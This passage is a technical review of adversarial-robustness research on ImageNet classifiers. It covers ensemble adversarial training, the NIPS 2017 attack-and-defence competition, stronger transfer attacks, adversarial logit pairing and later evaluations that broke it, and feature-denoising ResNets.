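The adversarially trained Inception v3 seemed robust to step l.l., which raised its error rate by less than 5 points, from 22.0% on clean images to 26.6%. Adding the random step raised the error rate to 64.8%, more than the 58.3% from an attack that computed two gradients. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this network's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. The conclusion applies only to this network, since the two-gradient attack was stronger than the random-step attack on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 and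 on both ordinary networks.

Transferred images gave the same diagnosis from another side. All the images in the next table come from step l.l. at ε = 16, and only the network that supplied the gradient changes:

| Network under attack | Its own gradient | Gradient from Inception v4 | Gradient from ordinary Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 43.8% | same network |
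| Inception v3, adversarial | 26.6% | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarial | 21.4% | 31.0% | 30.3% |

The white-box attack caused more errors than the transferred attacks on the ordinary networks, as expected, but fewer on the adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training gave some protection, since errors on adversarial images transferred from Inception v4 fell from 43.8% to 36.3%, but much less than the white-box figures implied.

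Adversarial training weakened the perturbations generated with Inception v3. Step l.l. images from the adversarially trained network gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, against 39.2% for images from the ordinary Inception v3. If the network had only become better at resisting the perturbations it saw in training, its own perturbations should have fooled Inception v4 as often as before.

The random step mainly helps attackers who have the model's weights. When the attack images were made using Inception v4 instead, adding the step lowered the adversarially trained Inception v3's error rate from 36.3% to 31.4%. Training with the random step did not at first protect models against iterative attacks either. A digit classifier trained on R+FGSM reached over 90% accuracy under that attack but 18.0% under PGD-20. Wong, Rice and Kolter had more success with a similar training method in 2020,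 after tuning the sizes of both steps.

### Ensemble adversarial training

The degenerate minimum exists because the network's weights influence the attack. Tramèr and colleagues therefore took some of the adversarial examples from other networks, whose weights stayed fixed. However the network in training changes, it cannot weaken those perturbations. They called the method ensemble adversarial training and applied it to three networks:

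| Network in training | Fixed source networks |
|---|---|
| Inception v3 ("ens3") | Inception v3, ResNet-50 |
| Inception v3 ("ens4") | Inception v3, ResNet-50, Inception-ResNet v2 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 ("ens") | Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 |

The 3 in ens3 and the 4 in ens4 are the number of sources of adversarial examples, counting both the fixed networks and the network in training. For each batch, the program picked one source at random and used it to replace half the images with step l.l. versions, as in 2016. On average, the network's own gradients supplied a third of the adversarial examples for ens3 and a quarter for ens4.

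The fixed networks never change, so their gradients for the whole training set can be computed once and stored. The method then requires less computation per batch than ordinary single-step adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues instead kept all the networks in memory, which forced them to halve the batch on each of their 50 machines to 16 images. The Inception v3 networks needed about 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for the 2016 network, partly because the batches were smaller and partly because the examples were harder.

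They also gave a theoretical reason to expect protection against attacks that the network had not met in training. It borrows a result about classifiers that train on data from several sources and then face data from another. With high probability,

$$|\hat{R} - R^*| \le \mathrm{disc} + 2R_N + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

Here R̂ is the average loss on the N training examples, R* is the expected loss under the future attack, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. R_N reflects how complex a function the network can fit, and shrinks as N grows. The term "disc" measures how differently the training attacks and the future attack affect the networks under consideration. The bound is of little use if the future attack is very different from the training attacks or much stronger, no matter how much data there is. For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues relied on experiments.

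They attacked each network with images from three networks that had played no part in training: Inception v4, a ResNet-50 of an earlier design, and a ResNet-101. Step l.l., R+Step-LL, FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD, each computed on the three networks separately and on all three together, made 20 transfer attacks. The last column gives the error rate under the most damaging of them at ε = 16:

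| Network | Training | Clean images | White-box step l.l. | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | ens3 | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | ens4 | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
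| Inception-ResNet v2 | ens | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Compared with ordinary adversarial training, ensemble adversarial training lowered the worst transfer error of Inception v3 from 40.8% to 33.4% and that of Inception-ResNet v2 from 34.5% to 27.0%. Error on clean images rose by 2.2 points for Inception v3 and 0.4 points for Inception-ResNet v2. Adding a third fixed source model lowered Inception v3's worst transfer error only from 34.0% to 33.4%, but raised its error under the white-box step l.l. attack from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues inferred that most of the benefit comes from separating the attack from the network being trained, and little from the variety of source models.

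The worst transfer attack also raised the larger network's error by only 6.8 points over its clean error, compared with 9.2 points for ens4. This fits the idea that more capacity helps, but the two architectures also differ in ways other than size.

Ensemble training reduced gradient masking. A single-step attack reached 13% of the iterative attack's loss on ens3 and 18% on ens4, up from 7%. The figure for an ordinary Inception v3 was 19%. A two-step attack was again more effective than R+Step-LL.

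However, the networks failed about as badly as before under white-box iterative attacks. Kannan and colleagues later ran a set of targeted white-box attacks with up to ten steps at ε up to 16. In the worst case, accuracy was 1.3% for the ensemble-trained Inception v3, 1.5% for the 2016 network and 0.7% for an ordinary network. Ensemble training had made the gradients more informative, but almost every image still had adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues argued that this matters to an attacker without the weights only if iterative perturbations transfer reliably between models. In their tests, these perturbations did not transfer reliably, and FGSM was the strongest transfer attack.

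### The NIPS 2017 competition

An independent test came the same year, when Google Brain organized a contest at NIPS, a machine learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Teams submitted attacks, which altered images, or defences, which classified them, and the organizers ran every attack against every defence. Attackers could not query the defences. For each batch of 100 images, the organizers drew ε from 4, 8, 12 and 16, and an attack had 500 seconds to process the batch. A defence's score was its accuracy averaged over all attacks.

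The ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 came first among 70 submissions in the first development round, scoring 95.3% to the runner-up's 89.9%. The images were easy by ImageNet standards, and the network classified 97.9% of the unaltered ones correctly. Tramèr and colleagues then published its weights so that other teams could build on it or attack it directly.

The final round used 5,000 secret images and drew 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones. After the contest, the organizers also computed each defence's accuracy under the single attack that hurt it most:

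| Defence | Final rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser in front of four networks | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding, then the ensemble-trained network | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Random changes to the image, then the ensemble-trained network | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Ensemble-trained network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winner's 95.3% matches the first-round score by coincidence. Used on its own, the network that had led the first round fell to 56th place, and at least one attack reduced its accuracy to 1.9%. Its weights were now public, so attackers no longer had to rely on adversarial examples transferring from other networks.

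The average is a lenient measure because it includes targeted attacks, which usually cause fewer errors, and gives weak submissions the same weight as strong ones. The raw scores imply that 145 attacks entered the calculation. A defence that classified every image correctly under 144 of them and none under the last would average 99.3%, although a real attacker would choose the last. Kurakin and colleagues similarly concluded that even a defence with high average accuracy remains vulnerable to an adversary who can find the right examples. Worst-case scores, the best of which was 53.6%, also cover only the attacks that teams submitted.

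The winning team, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), explain in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* that an ordinary denoiser removes most of a perturbation, but what remains grows from layer to layer until it changes the prediction. They therefore trained their denoiser to make a classifier's high-level features for the cleaned image match those for the unperturbed image. Two of the four classifiers they used with it had gone through ensemble adversarial training. According to Kannan and colleagues, all of the top ten defence teams used that method in some way.

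### Stronger transfer attacks

The same team won both attack tracks with the momentum method that Dong and colleagues published. The method attacks several networks at once by averaging their logits, the class scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. An image that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. Tramèr and colleagues had found no benefit from combining their three held-out networks, but they had not used momentum.

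To imitate an attacker without the weights, Dong and colleagues left out one ensemble-trained network at a time and attacked six others together, including the remaining two ensemble-trained ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, later did far more damage with only three sources, none of them an Inception network. Their method uses the structure of residual networks. A block that outputs z + F(z) multiplies the gradient by 1 + ∂F/∂z on the way back to the image, and they replaced this factor with

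$$1 + \gamma \frac{\partial F}{\partial z}, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

A small γ gives more weight to the part of the gradient that bypasses the block, and perturbations from that part transfer better. For the strongest version, they combined this with a method that makes the perturbation less dependent on exact pixel positions. The figures are the shares of altered images that each network misclassified at ε = 16:

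| Transfer attack | Inception v3, ens3 | Inception v3, ens4 | Inception-ResNet v2, ens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on six networks (Dong and colleagues) | 15.4% | 15.0% | 6.4% |
| Iterative attack on six networks (same study) | 18.6% | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| Iterative attack with momentum on six networks (same study) | 37.6% | 40.3% | 23.3% |
| PGD on three networks (Wu and colleagues) | 37.6% | 32.7% | 23.5% |
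| Combined method on three networks (same study) | 87.7% | 85.1% | 77.8% |

Unlike Tramèr and colleagues, Dong and colleagues used only images that every network already classified correctly, which makes their rates somewhat lower than Tramèr and colleagues' error rates. The gains within each study are large enough that this difference hardly matters.

The competition's other defences were not much more robust. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) describes an attack that randomly transforms the image before computing each gradient, and reports an average success rate of 73.0% against the top defences and the official baselines, compared with 66.4% for the attack that had won the competition.

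In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added a note to their paper acknowledging that the attack by Wu and colleagues cut the accuracy of the paper's most robust network to 22%, and that training on multi-step attacks had superseded their method. The three networks have remained a standard target. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports success rates of 89.5%, 90.0% and 82.5% against them, with only Inception v3 and Inception v4 as source models.

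Kannan and colleagues found another weakness in 2018 by changing the source network instead of refining the attack. They ran a plain iterative attack towards a random class on a network they had trained on multi-step adversarial examples with an additional loss term. The resulting images reduced the accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception v3 to 47.1%, compared with 66.6% under the worst transfer attack in the 2017 tests.

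Kannan and colleagues suggested that the attack was so strong because its source network had gone through multi-step adversarial training, and pointed to earlier results from Mądry and colleagues in which perturbations from adversarially trained networks transferred more readily. In the 2017 tests, iterative attacks computed on ordinary networks had done less damage than FGSM, so the source network is the most likely cause, though the additional loss term may have contributed. Single-step adversarial training, by contrast, made a source network's perturbations less able to fool other networks. The 2016 case for black-box safety relied on the assumption that iterative attacks transfer poorly, but the iterative attack was the strongest transfer attack that Kannan and colleagues tried on this network.

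## Multi-step training and adversarial logit pairing, 2018

By early 2018, training on PGD examples was one of the few defences with a good record. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine recent defences and broke six completely and one partly. PGD training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, withstood their attacks, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. But nobody had made it work on ImageNet, and Athalye and colleagues cited the 2016 experiments as evidence that adversarial training was difficult at that scale. Kannan and colleagues set out to test whether it could be done.

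### PGD training on 50 GPUs

"Adversarial Logit Pairing" used Inception v3 again to allow comparison with the earlier work. As in 2016, 50 machines split each batch of 1,600 images. Each machine had one Nvidia P100 graphics card, and three more machines served as backups. Training took about six days to converge.

The updates were synchronous, so all the machines computed their gradients with the same weights, and the weights changed only after the system combined the gradients. Kannan and colleagues also tried letting each machine update the weights on its own schedule, but gradients then arrived after other machines had already changed the weights, and training converged poorly.

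The failed attempt of 2016 had started each iterative attack at the original image. Kannan and colleagues started at a random point, as PGD does, and aimed every training attack at a chosen wrong class. They also kept clean images in training, because they found that this worked better than the pure min-max objective and preserved clean accuracy:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

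They tested the network with eight kinds of targeted white-box attack, both single-step and multi-step, and counted only the most damaging. After six days of multi-step training, the network was 3.9% accurate at ε = 16, which was 2.4 percentage points better than the 1.5% of the single-step network from 2016.

### The logit-pairing loss

Kannan and colleagues then added a term to the loss. Adversarial logit pairing penalizes any difference between the logits (class scores) for a clean image and those for its altered version:

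$$J(\theta) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left\| f(x_i;\theta) - f(x_i^{adv};\theta) \right\|_2^2$$

Here J is the loss for mixed training, f(x;θ) is the list of logits for image x, m is the number of pairs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat the logits 5 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, and gives the altered version 3, 2.5 and 0. It classifies both correctly, but its probability for "cat" falls from 98% to 60%. The pairing term is 2² + 1.5² + 0² = 6.25, and training can reduce it by bringing the two sets of logits closer.

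Kannan and colleagues noted that in ordinary adversarial training, the original photograph and its altered version both carry the label "cat", but nothing in the loss connects the altered image to the photograph it came from. They hypothesized that pairing makes a network rely on features that survive the perturbation, such as the position of the cat's ears, and ignore the spurious ones that an attacker exploits.

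The improvement on ImageNet was large. These are the worst results for Inception v3 under white-box attacks of up to ten steps:

| Training | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Ensemble adversarial training, 2017 | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| Single-step adversarial training, 2016 | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| PGD with mixed batches | 3.9% | 10.3% |
| PGD with mixed batches and logit pairing | 27.9% | 55.4% |

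Accuracy on clean images was 72%. Pairing raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 36.5% to 46.7%, and adversarial images generated with the paired network greatly reduced the accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception v3. Pairing helped less on smaller datasets, raising white-box accuracy by 3.2 points on MNIST and 2.5 points on SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, compared with 24 points on ImageNet.

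Kannan and colleagues also trained a ResNet-101 with logit pairing, to see whether residual connections affected robustness. It scored 30.2% under white-box attacks, 2.3 points more than Inception v3, but 36.0% under transfer attacks, 10.7 points less. These results are too mixed to support a claim about network size, even if the scores are accurate.

There is a less flattering explanation of why pairing helps. In the cat example, halving every logit cuts the penalty from 6.25 to 1.56 without making either prediction more robust. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, showed that the term always pulls in this direction. If γ is a common scale factor for the logits, then for one class with logits ℓ (clean) and ℓ′ (altered),

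$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \gamma} \, \frac{1}{2}\left(\gamma \ell - \gamma \ell'\right)^2 = \gamma \left(\ell - \ell'\right)^2$$

For positive γ this is never negative, so gradient descent shrinks the logits until shrinking them further would raise the ordinary classification loss too much, since that loss is low only when the logits differ between classes. In an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, pairing reduced the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. When Summers and Dinneen penalized large logits instead, they recovered slightly more than half of pairing's benefit under a ten-step attack.

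More recent work has kept logit pairing but changed the penalty. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, found on a small artificial dataset that pairing raised robustness but clearly lowered clean accuracy. They argue that requiring the two sets of logits to match in absolute size is too strict, and align their relative sizes instead. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) penalizes the largest distance between logits that any permitted perturbation can cause, to prepare a network for attacks that appear later.

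### Running the attack for longer

Ten steps is a short attack at ε = 16. Kannan and colleagues used steps of at most 2, so a pixel value could move by at most 20 in total. A value that started at the lower limit would have had to move by 32 to reach the upper limit.

Four months after the paper appeared, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* reports the results. The accompanying test program ran PGD for 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues then wrote their own version of the attack and ran it until it stopped making progress, for at most 1,000 steps. At ε = 16, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network assigned 98.6% of the images to the class the attacker had chosen at random. An untargeted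 attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

They gave three criticisms of the method. One was that it trains on the wrong images. They wrote the objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \, D\left(f(x;\theta), f(x+\delta^*;\theta)\right)\right]$$

where δ* is the perturbation that the attack finds and D is the distance between the logits. The classification loss L applies to the clean image, whereas the min-max objective applies it only to the worst image within the limit. This formula is harsher than the recipe in the paper, which also includes a classification loss on altered images. The general worry about clean images was sound, as Xie and Yuille's experiments with ResNet-152 confirmed a year later.

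Engstrom and colleagues also objected to training on targeted attacks. These attacks push a photograph towards one chosen class instead of maximizing the loss, so training no longer approximates the inner maximum. Kannan and colleagues had justified using targeted attacks by citing Athalye and colleagues, who preferred them for judging how good an attack is. But in the same passage, Athalye and colleagues warned that resisting untargeted attacks is the harder task for a defender.

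This objection is right about what a defence should have to show, but it can't explain the 0.6%, because the attack that produced that figure was targeted. The later ResNet-152 results at ε = 16 suggest that networks trained on targeted examples can resist long targeted attacks and still do badly under untargeted ones, which is the weakness Engstrom and colleagues had in mind.

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual test images, along the sign of the gradient in one direction and a random pattern in the other. Around some images, the loss surface of the network with logit pairing was lower and bumpier than that of an ordinary network. PGD needed more steps to find adversarial examples for the network with pairing but still succeeded, and at ε = 16 the accuracy of both networks fell to roughly 0%.

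### Which network failed

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged in private correspondence that Engstrom and colleagues had broken the network, but said that the figures in their paper came from other models, which they had not released.

The attacked model differed substantially from the one behind the 27.9% result. The notes accompanying the attack code, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, describe a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet images reduced to 64×64 pixels, but the 27.9% came from an Inception v3. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports a clean accuracy of 49.0% for the public logit-pairing model, far below the 72% in the paper. According to *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018), the attacked network's classification loss covered only clean images, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining pairing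 with mixed PGD training. The 0.6% result therefore shows that the released model was not robust, but the Inception v3 model was not tested.

Mosbach and colleagues therefore tried several combinations on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the dataset. They trained their own 50-layer ResNets and also attacked a second model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Their strong attack ran 400 steps from each of 100 random starting points and kept the most damaging result. Both attacks in the table are targeted, at ε = 16:

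| Training | Clean | 10 steps, one start | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model with logit pairing | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Clean images with logit pairing | 53.5% | 17.2% | 0.8% |
| Mixed batches | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Mixed batches with logit pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial images only | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Adversarial images only, with logit pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

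The released model ranked first under the short attack but second to last under the long one. Adding pairing to mixed training raised accuracy under attack by 4.1 points, so pairing may help somewhat, but leaving out the clean images instead raised it by 6.9. Without clean images, pairing added 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether even the 4.1-point gain was real, since a distorted loss surface could still prevent the stronger attack from finding adversarial examples.

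Kannan and colleagues also proposed logit squeezing, which penalizes large logits and needs no adversarial examples. Mosbach and colleagues trained a network this way on MNIST. Its accuracy was 70.6% under PGD with the usual settings, but fell to 5.0% when they used larger steps, more steps and 10,000 random starts. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, shrinking the logits accounted for half of pairing's benefit under a short attack, so some of that benefit may be gradient masking too.

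Adversarial logit pairing worked better on small datasets. On MNIST, a network with mixed training and pairing kept 89.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, versus 88.2% without pairing. Pairing may also help against ordinary image damage. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) reports that a public Tiny ImageNet model with logit pairing changed its predictions 41% less often under gradually varying noise, blur, weather effects and similar disturbances.

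### The re-implementation of 2019

Xie and Yuille ran the missing test on full ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-101 with logit pairing and the paper's settings, except that they used 48 graphics cards instead of 50. It scored 38.1% under PGD-10, somewhat above the published 30.2%, perhaps because the attacks differed, but only 2.1% under PGD-2000. The original weights never became public, but this result is strong evidence that the original model would have failed in the same way.

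Xie and Yuille then moved to their own recipe one setting at a time, changing the learning-rate schedule, the initial learning rate, the optimizer, the starting point of the training attack, the number of graphics cards, the network, and finally the number of attack steps in training. The first seven runs all used PGD-10 in training, and their accuracy under PGD-2000 stayed between 0.7% and 3.3%. Replacing PGD-10 with PGD-30 in the last run raised that accuracy from 3.3% to 23.0%.

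They also trained the ResNet-152 with two other numbers of steps. All the networks below used logit pairing, and all the attacks are targeted, at ε = 16:

| Network | PGD steps in training | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-500 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, original settings | 10 | 38.1% | not reported | not reported | 2.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 5 | 49.6% | 5.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 10 | 47.3% | 22.4% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
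| ResNet-152 | 20 | 50.1% | 33.4% | 25.2% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 30 | 48.8% | 34.1% | 27.3% | 23.0% |

These ResNet-152 networks have similar accuracies under a ten-step attack. The network trained with five steps even scores higher than the one trained with thirty, although their accuracies under PGD-2000 are 0.3% and 23.0%. This is only partly because ten steps cover a short distance. A hundred steps of size 1 can move any pixel value from one limit to the other, yet the accuracy of the PGD-10-trained network still fell from 22.4% at 100 steps to 3.3% at 2,000, because the attack needed the extra steps to search the loss surface. The 23.0% probably still overstates robustness, since accuracy was still falling at 2,000 steps.

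Logit pairing contributed little. Without it, mixed training of the same ResNet-152 gave 3.2% accuracy against PGD-2000 when training used PGD-10, and 20.9% when it used PGD-30. Pairing raised these figures by 0.1 and 2.1 points.

### Whether PGD training scales to ImageNet

Two groups drew opposite conclusions from the 3.9%. Kannan and colleagues said that they had answered the open question and that PGD training could converge on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues summarized the same paper as claiming that the method of Mądry and colleagues was ineffective at that scale. In their table, they also listed PGD training at 1.5%, which was actually the score of the single-step network from 2016.

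Later results contradict the pessimistic reading. Xie and Yuille's mixed training reached 20.9% accuracy without logit pairing, under an attack 200 times as long as the one that had reduced accuracy to 3.9%. Training only on adversarial images gave 36.8% under PGD-2000 even with PGD-10, so using ten steps in training causes failure when combined with clean images, but not by itself. In 2018, Xie and colleagues had already obtained 49.7% under PGD-10 from a plain ResNet-101 trained only on PGD-30 examples, though they cautioned that their system differed from that of Kannan and colleagues in several ways.

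None of this fully explains the 3.9% accuracy. Xie and Yuille's ResNet-152, trained with mixed batches and PGD-10, was just as fragile under PGD-2000, but it kept 56.6% accuracy under PGD-10. Kannan and colleagues' Inception v3 had already lost nearly all its accuracy under attacks of that length. The harsher scoring, which counted the worst of eight attacks, may explain some of the gap, and the optimizer or the architecture may explain more. Nobody repeated the experiment on Inception v3 with the better training recipe.

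The larger network probably does not explain the recovery. When training used logit pairing and PGD-10, moving to ResNet-152 made no significant difference under PGD-2000. The jump to 23.0% came from training that same network against a stronger attack, which took nearly three times the computation per update.

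## Feature-denoising networks trained on 128 GPUs, 2018

Xie and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University and Facebook AI Research, used 128 graphics cards (GPUs) for adversarial training, compared with the 53, including three backups, that Kannan and colleagues had used. They tested adding blocks to the network that smooth out noise in its internal features. Their best network kept 55.7% accuracy under random-target PGD-10 at ε = 16, twice the 27.9% that logit pairing had reached. A ResNet-152 without the new blocks scored 52.5%, so most of the increase came from other differences.

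### From small pixel changes to noisy features

A convolutional network converts an image into feature maps, grids of numbers that record where in the image each learned pattern appears. Xie and colleagues compared the feature maps that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training produced for unaltered photographs and for PGD versions at ε = 16. The network classified the altered version of a digital clock photograph as a space heater. In a map from the middle of the network, activity for the original photograph was mainly around meaningful content, while the altered version also produced activity in irrelevant areas.

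The perturbation limit applies to pixels but not to the network's features. Each layer can amplify the disturbance from the layer before, as Liao and colleagues had found when they designed their denoiser for the 2017 competition. Deeper in the network, false activations may be strong enough to obscure the real ones.

The evidence that adversarial attacks add noise to a network's features is a set of pictures. Xie and colleagues believed the noise was real, but acknowledged that it was easy to see and hard to measure, because adding a block or changing the training method tends to shift the size and distribution of all the features. A lower noise reading for one network could mean only that its features are smaller. Without a measurement, the main test of their idea is whether denoising raises accuracy under attack, and accuracy can rise for other reasons.

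Defences that clean up the image before classifying it had a poor record. Athalye and colleagues had shown that a white-box attacker can get past them by approximating the gradient of the cleaning step. The new blocks don't even require this approximation, because the attacker can compute exact gradients through them. If the blocks have an advantage, it is that adversarial training adjusts them together with the rest of the network, on images that already exploit their weaknesses.

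### The denoising block

Each block smooths the features, passes the result through a 1×1 convolution, and adds it to the original features. The smoothing method that worked best was non-local means, an image-denoising technique from 2005. It replaces the features at each location with a weighted average over all locations in the map:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)} \sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j, \qquad z_i = x_i + W y_i$$

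Here x_i is the list of features at location i, one from each feature map. The function f gives more weight to locations with similar features, and C(x) normalizes the weights. W is the 1×1 convolution, which mixes the feature maps at each location separately. The skip connection adds x_i, and z_i is the output of the block.

In the "Gaussian" version, the weights are

$$f(x_i, x_j) = e^{\theta(x_i)^{T}\phi(x_j)/\sqrt{d}}, \qquad C(x) = \sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)$$

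where θ and φ are two more 1×1 convolutions and d is the number of channels. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, compute their self-attention weights in the same way. Unlike a transformer, the block averages the features themselves instead of a learned re-encoding of them, so each smoothed map still corresponds to one original map. A simpler "dot-product" version uses f = x_iᵀx_j and divides by the number of locations, which requires no additional parameters.

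Suppose one location has the features (2, 1.5), where the 2 marks a real edge and the 1.5 is noise. Twenty other locations show the same edge without noise, with features (2, 0). If θ and φ leave the features unchanged, each clean location gets a weight of 4.0% and the noisy location gets 19.7%. The weighted average is (2, 0.30), which keeps the edge and removes four fifths of the noise. If W also changes nothing, the block outputs (2, 1.5) + (2, 0.30) = (4, 1.80), and the noise falls from 75% of the signal to 45%.

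The averaging would also smooth out a genuine detail that appears at only one location, so the skip connection preserves the original features. Training sets W, which determines how much of the smoothed version to mix in.

ResNet-152 has 50 residual blocks in four stages, res2 to res5, each with a coarser grid than the one before. Xie and colleagues put one denoising block at the end of each stage. They also tried mean, median and bilateral filters over a 3×3 neighbourhood. The bilateral filter applies the non-local formula to nearby locations.

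### The training recipe

The networks were trained only on adversarial images, generated by PGD-30 with ε = 16 and a step size of 1, targeting a wrong class chosen at random. Thirty steps of size 1 can move a pixel value across almost its entire allowed range, which the shorter attack in the logit-pairing experiments could not do. The attack started at a random point within the limit in 80% of batches and at the original image in the rest.

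Each GPU processed 32 images at a time, for a total batch of 4,096. One pass through ImageNet therefore took about 313 updates, and all 110 passes took about 34,400. Xie and colleagues divided the learning rate by ten after 35, 70 and 95 passes, and used label smoothing of 0.1.

Training the plain ResNet-152 took about 52 hours on 128 Nvidia V100 cards, or 128 × 52 = 6,656 GPU-hours. It would have taken about nine months on a single card. The plain ResNet-101 took 38 hours, or 4,864 GPU-hours. Both used fewer GPU-hours than the earlier, unsuccessful recipe of Kannan and colleagues, which took about 7,600 on older P100 cards.

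### How much the denoising added

Xie and colleagues tested their networks with white-box PGD attacks that targeted random classes. They also tried FGSM and two other iterative attacks, but PGD was the strongest.

| Network | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 with logit pairing | 72.0% | 27.9% | not reported | not reported |
| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
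| ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |

The 41.7% comes from *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018), which compares the plain network with its own.

Under PGD-10, the best network is 27.8 points more accurate than logit pairing. The plain ResNet-152 accounts for 24.6 of those points and the denoising blocks for 3.2. The 24.6 points reflect several changes, including a different architecture, longer attacks in training and the removal of clean images. The plain network's 39.2% accuracy under PGD-2000 is more impressive, since Xie and Yuille's later copy of the logit-pairing recipe reached only 2.1%.

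The denoising network kept its advantage under longer attacks. As the attack went from 10 to 2,000 steps, the plain network's accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points and the denoising network's by 13.1. If the denoising blocks had only slowed the attack, the gap should have narrowed with more steps.

Adding depth helped almost as much as adding four denoising blocks. The plain ResNet-101 scored 49.7% under PGD-10, and the 51 extra layers of ResNet-152 raised accuracy by 2.8 points and training time by about 37%. It therefore matters whether the blocks helped because of what they compute or because they made the network larger.

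### Controls for network size

Xie and colleagues trained several other versions of ResNet-152 with the same recipe. One had four "null" blocks, which keep the 1×1 convolution and the skip connection but do no smoothing. Another had four extra ordinary residual blocks of three layers each, making it a ResNet-164.

Under PGD with up to 100 steps, the ordinary blocks improved accuracy, but every kind of denoising block improved it more. Even simple mean filtering beat the null block, which has the same number of parameters, so parameter count alone doesn't explain the gain.

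Removing parts of the block produced larger changes:

| ResNet-152 with Gaussian non-local blocks | PGD-10 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blocks | 55.7% | 45.5% |
| Without the 1×1 convolution | 52.1% | 36.8% |
| Without the skip connection | training failed | training failed |

Without the 1×1 convolution, the network scored 0.4 points lower than the plain ResNet-152 under PGD-10 and 4.9 points lower under PGD-100. Smoothing the features can therefore hurt if the network cannot adjust how it uses the result. Without the skip connection, training was unstable and the loss never went down.

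With ordinary training, the denoising blocks barely changed clean accuracy. The plain ResNet-152 scored 78.91% and the denoising version 79.08%, while the null blocks and the additional ordinary blocks gained almost as much. Xie and colleagues trained the plain network three times, and its accuracy varied by 0.09 points. They gave no such range for adversarial training, where each repeat would have taken another 6,700 GPU-hours, so it is unknown how much of a 3-point gain could be due to chance.

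They took the contrast as support for their explanation that blocks that remove feature noise should help only when there is noise to remove. That explanation fits less well with their finding that, after adversarial training, the denoising network was also 3.0 points better on clean images, which contain no adversarial noise.

Kurakin and colleagues had compared networks of different widths by their ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy. If the plain network kept its ratio but had the denoising network's higher clean accuracy, it would reach 55.0% under PGD-10 and 41.1% under PGD-2000. The denoising network reached 55.7% and 42.6%, only 0.7 and 1.5 points more. The ratio is a crude correction, but the blocks may mainly have helped the network fit a difficult training task. Changes to normalization later produced gains of similar size without any denoising.

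### The 2018 competition

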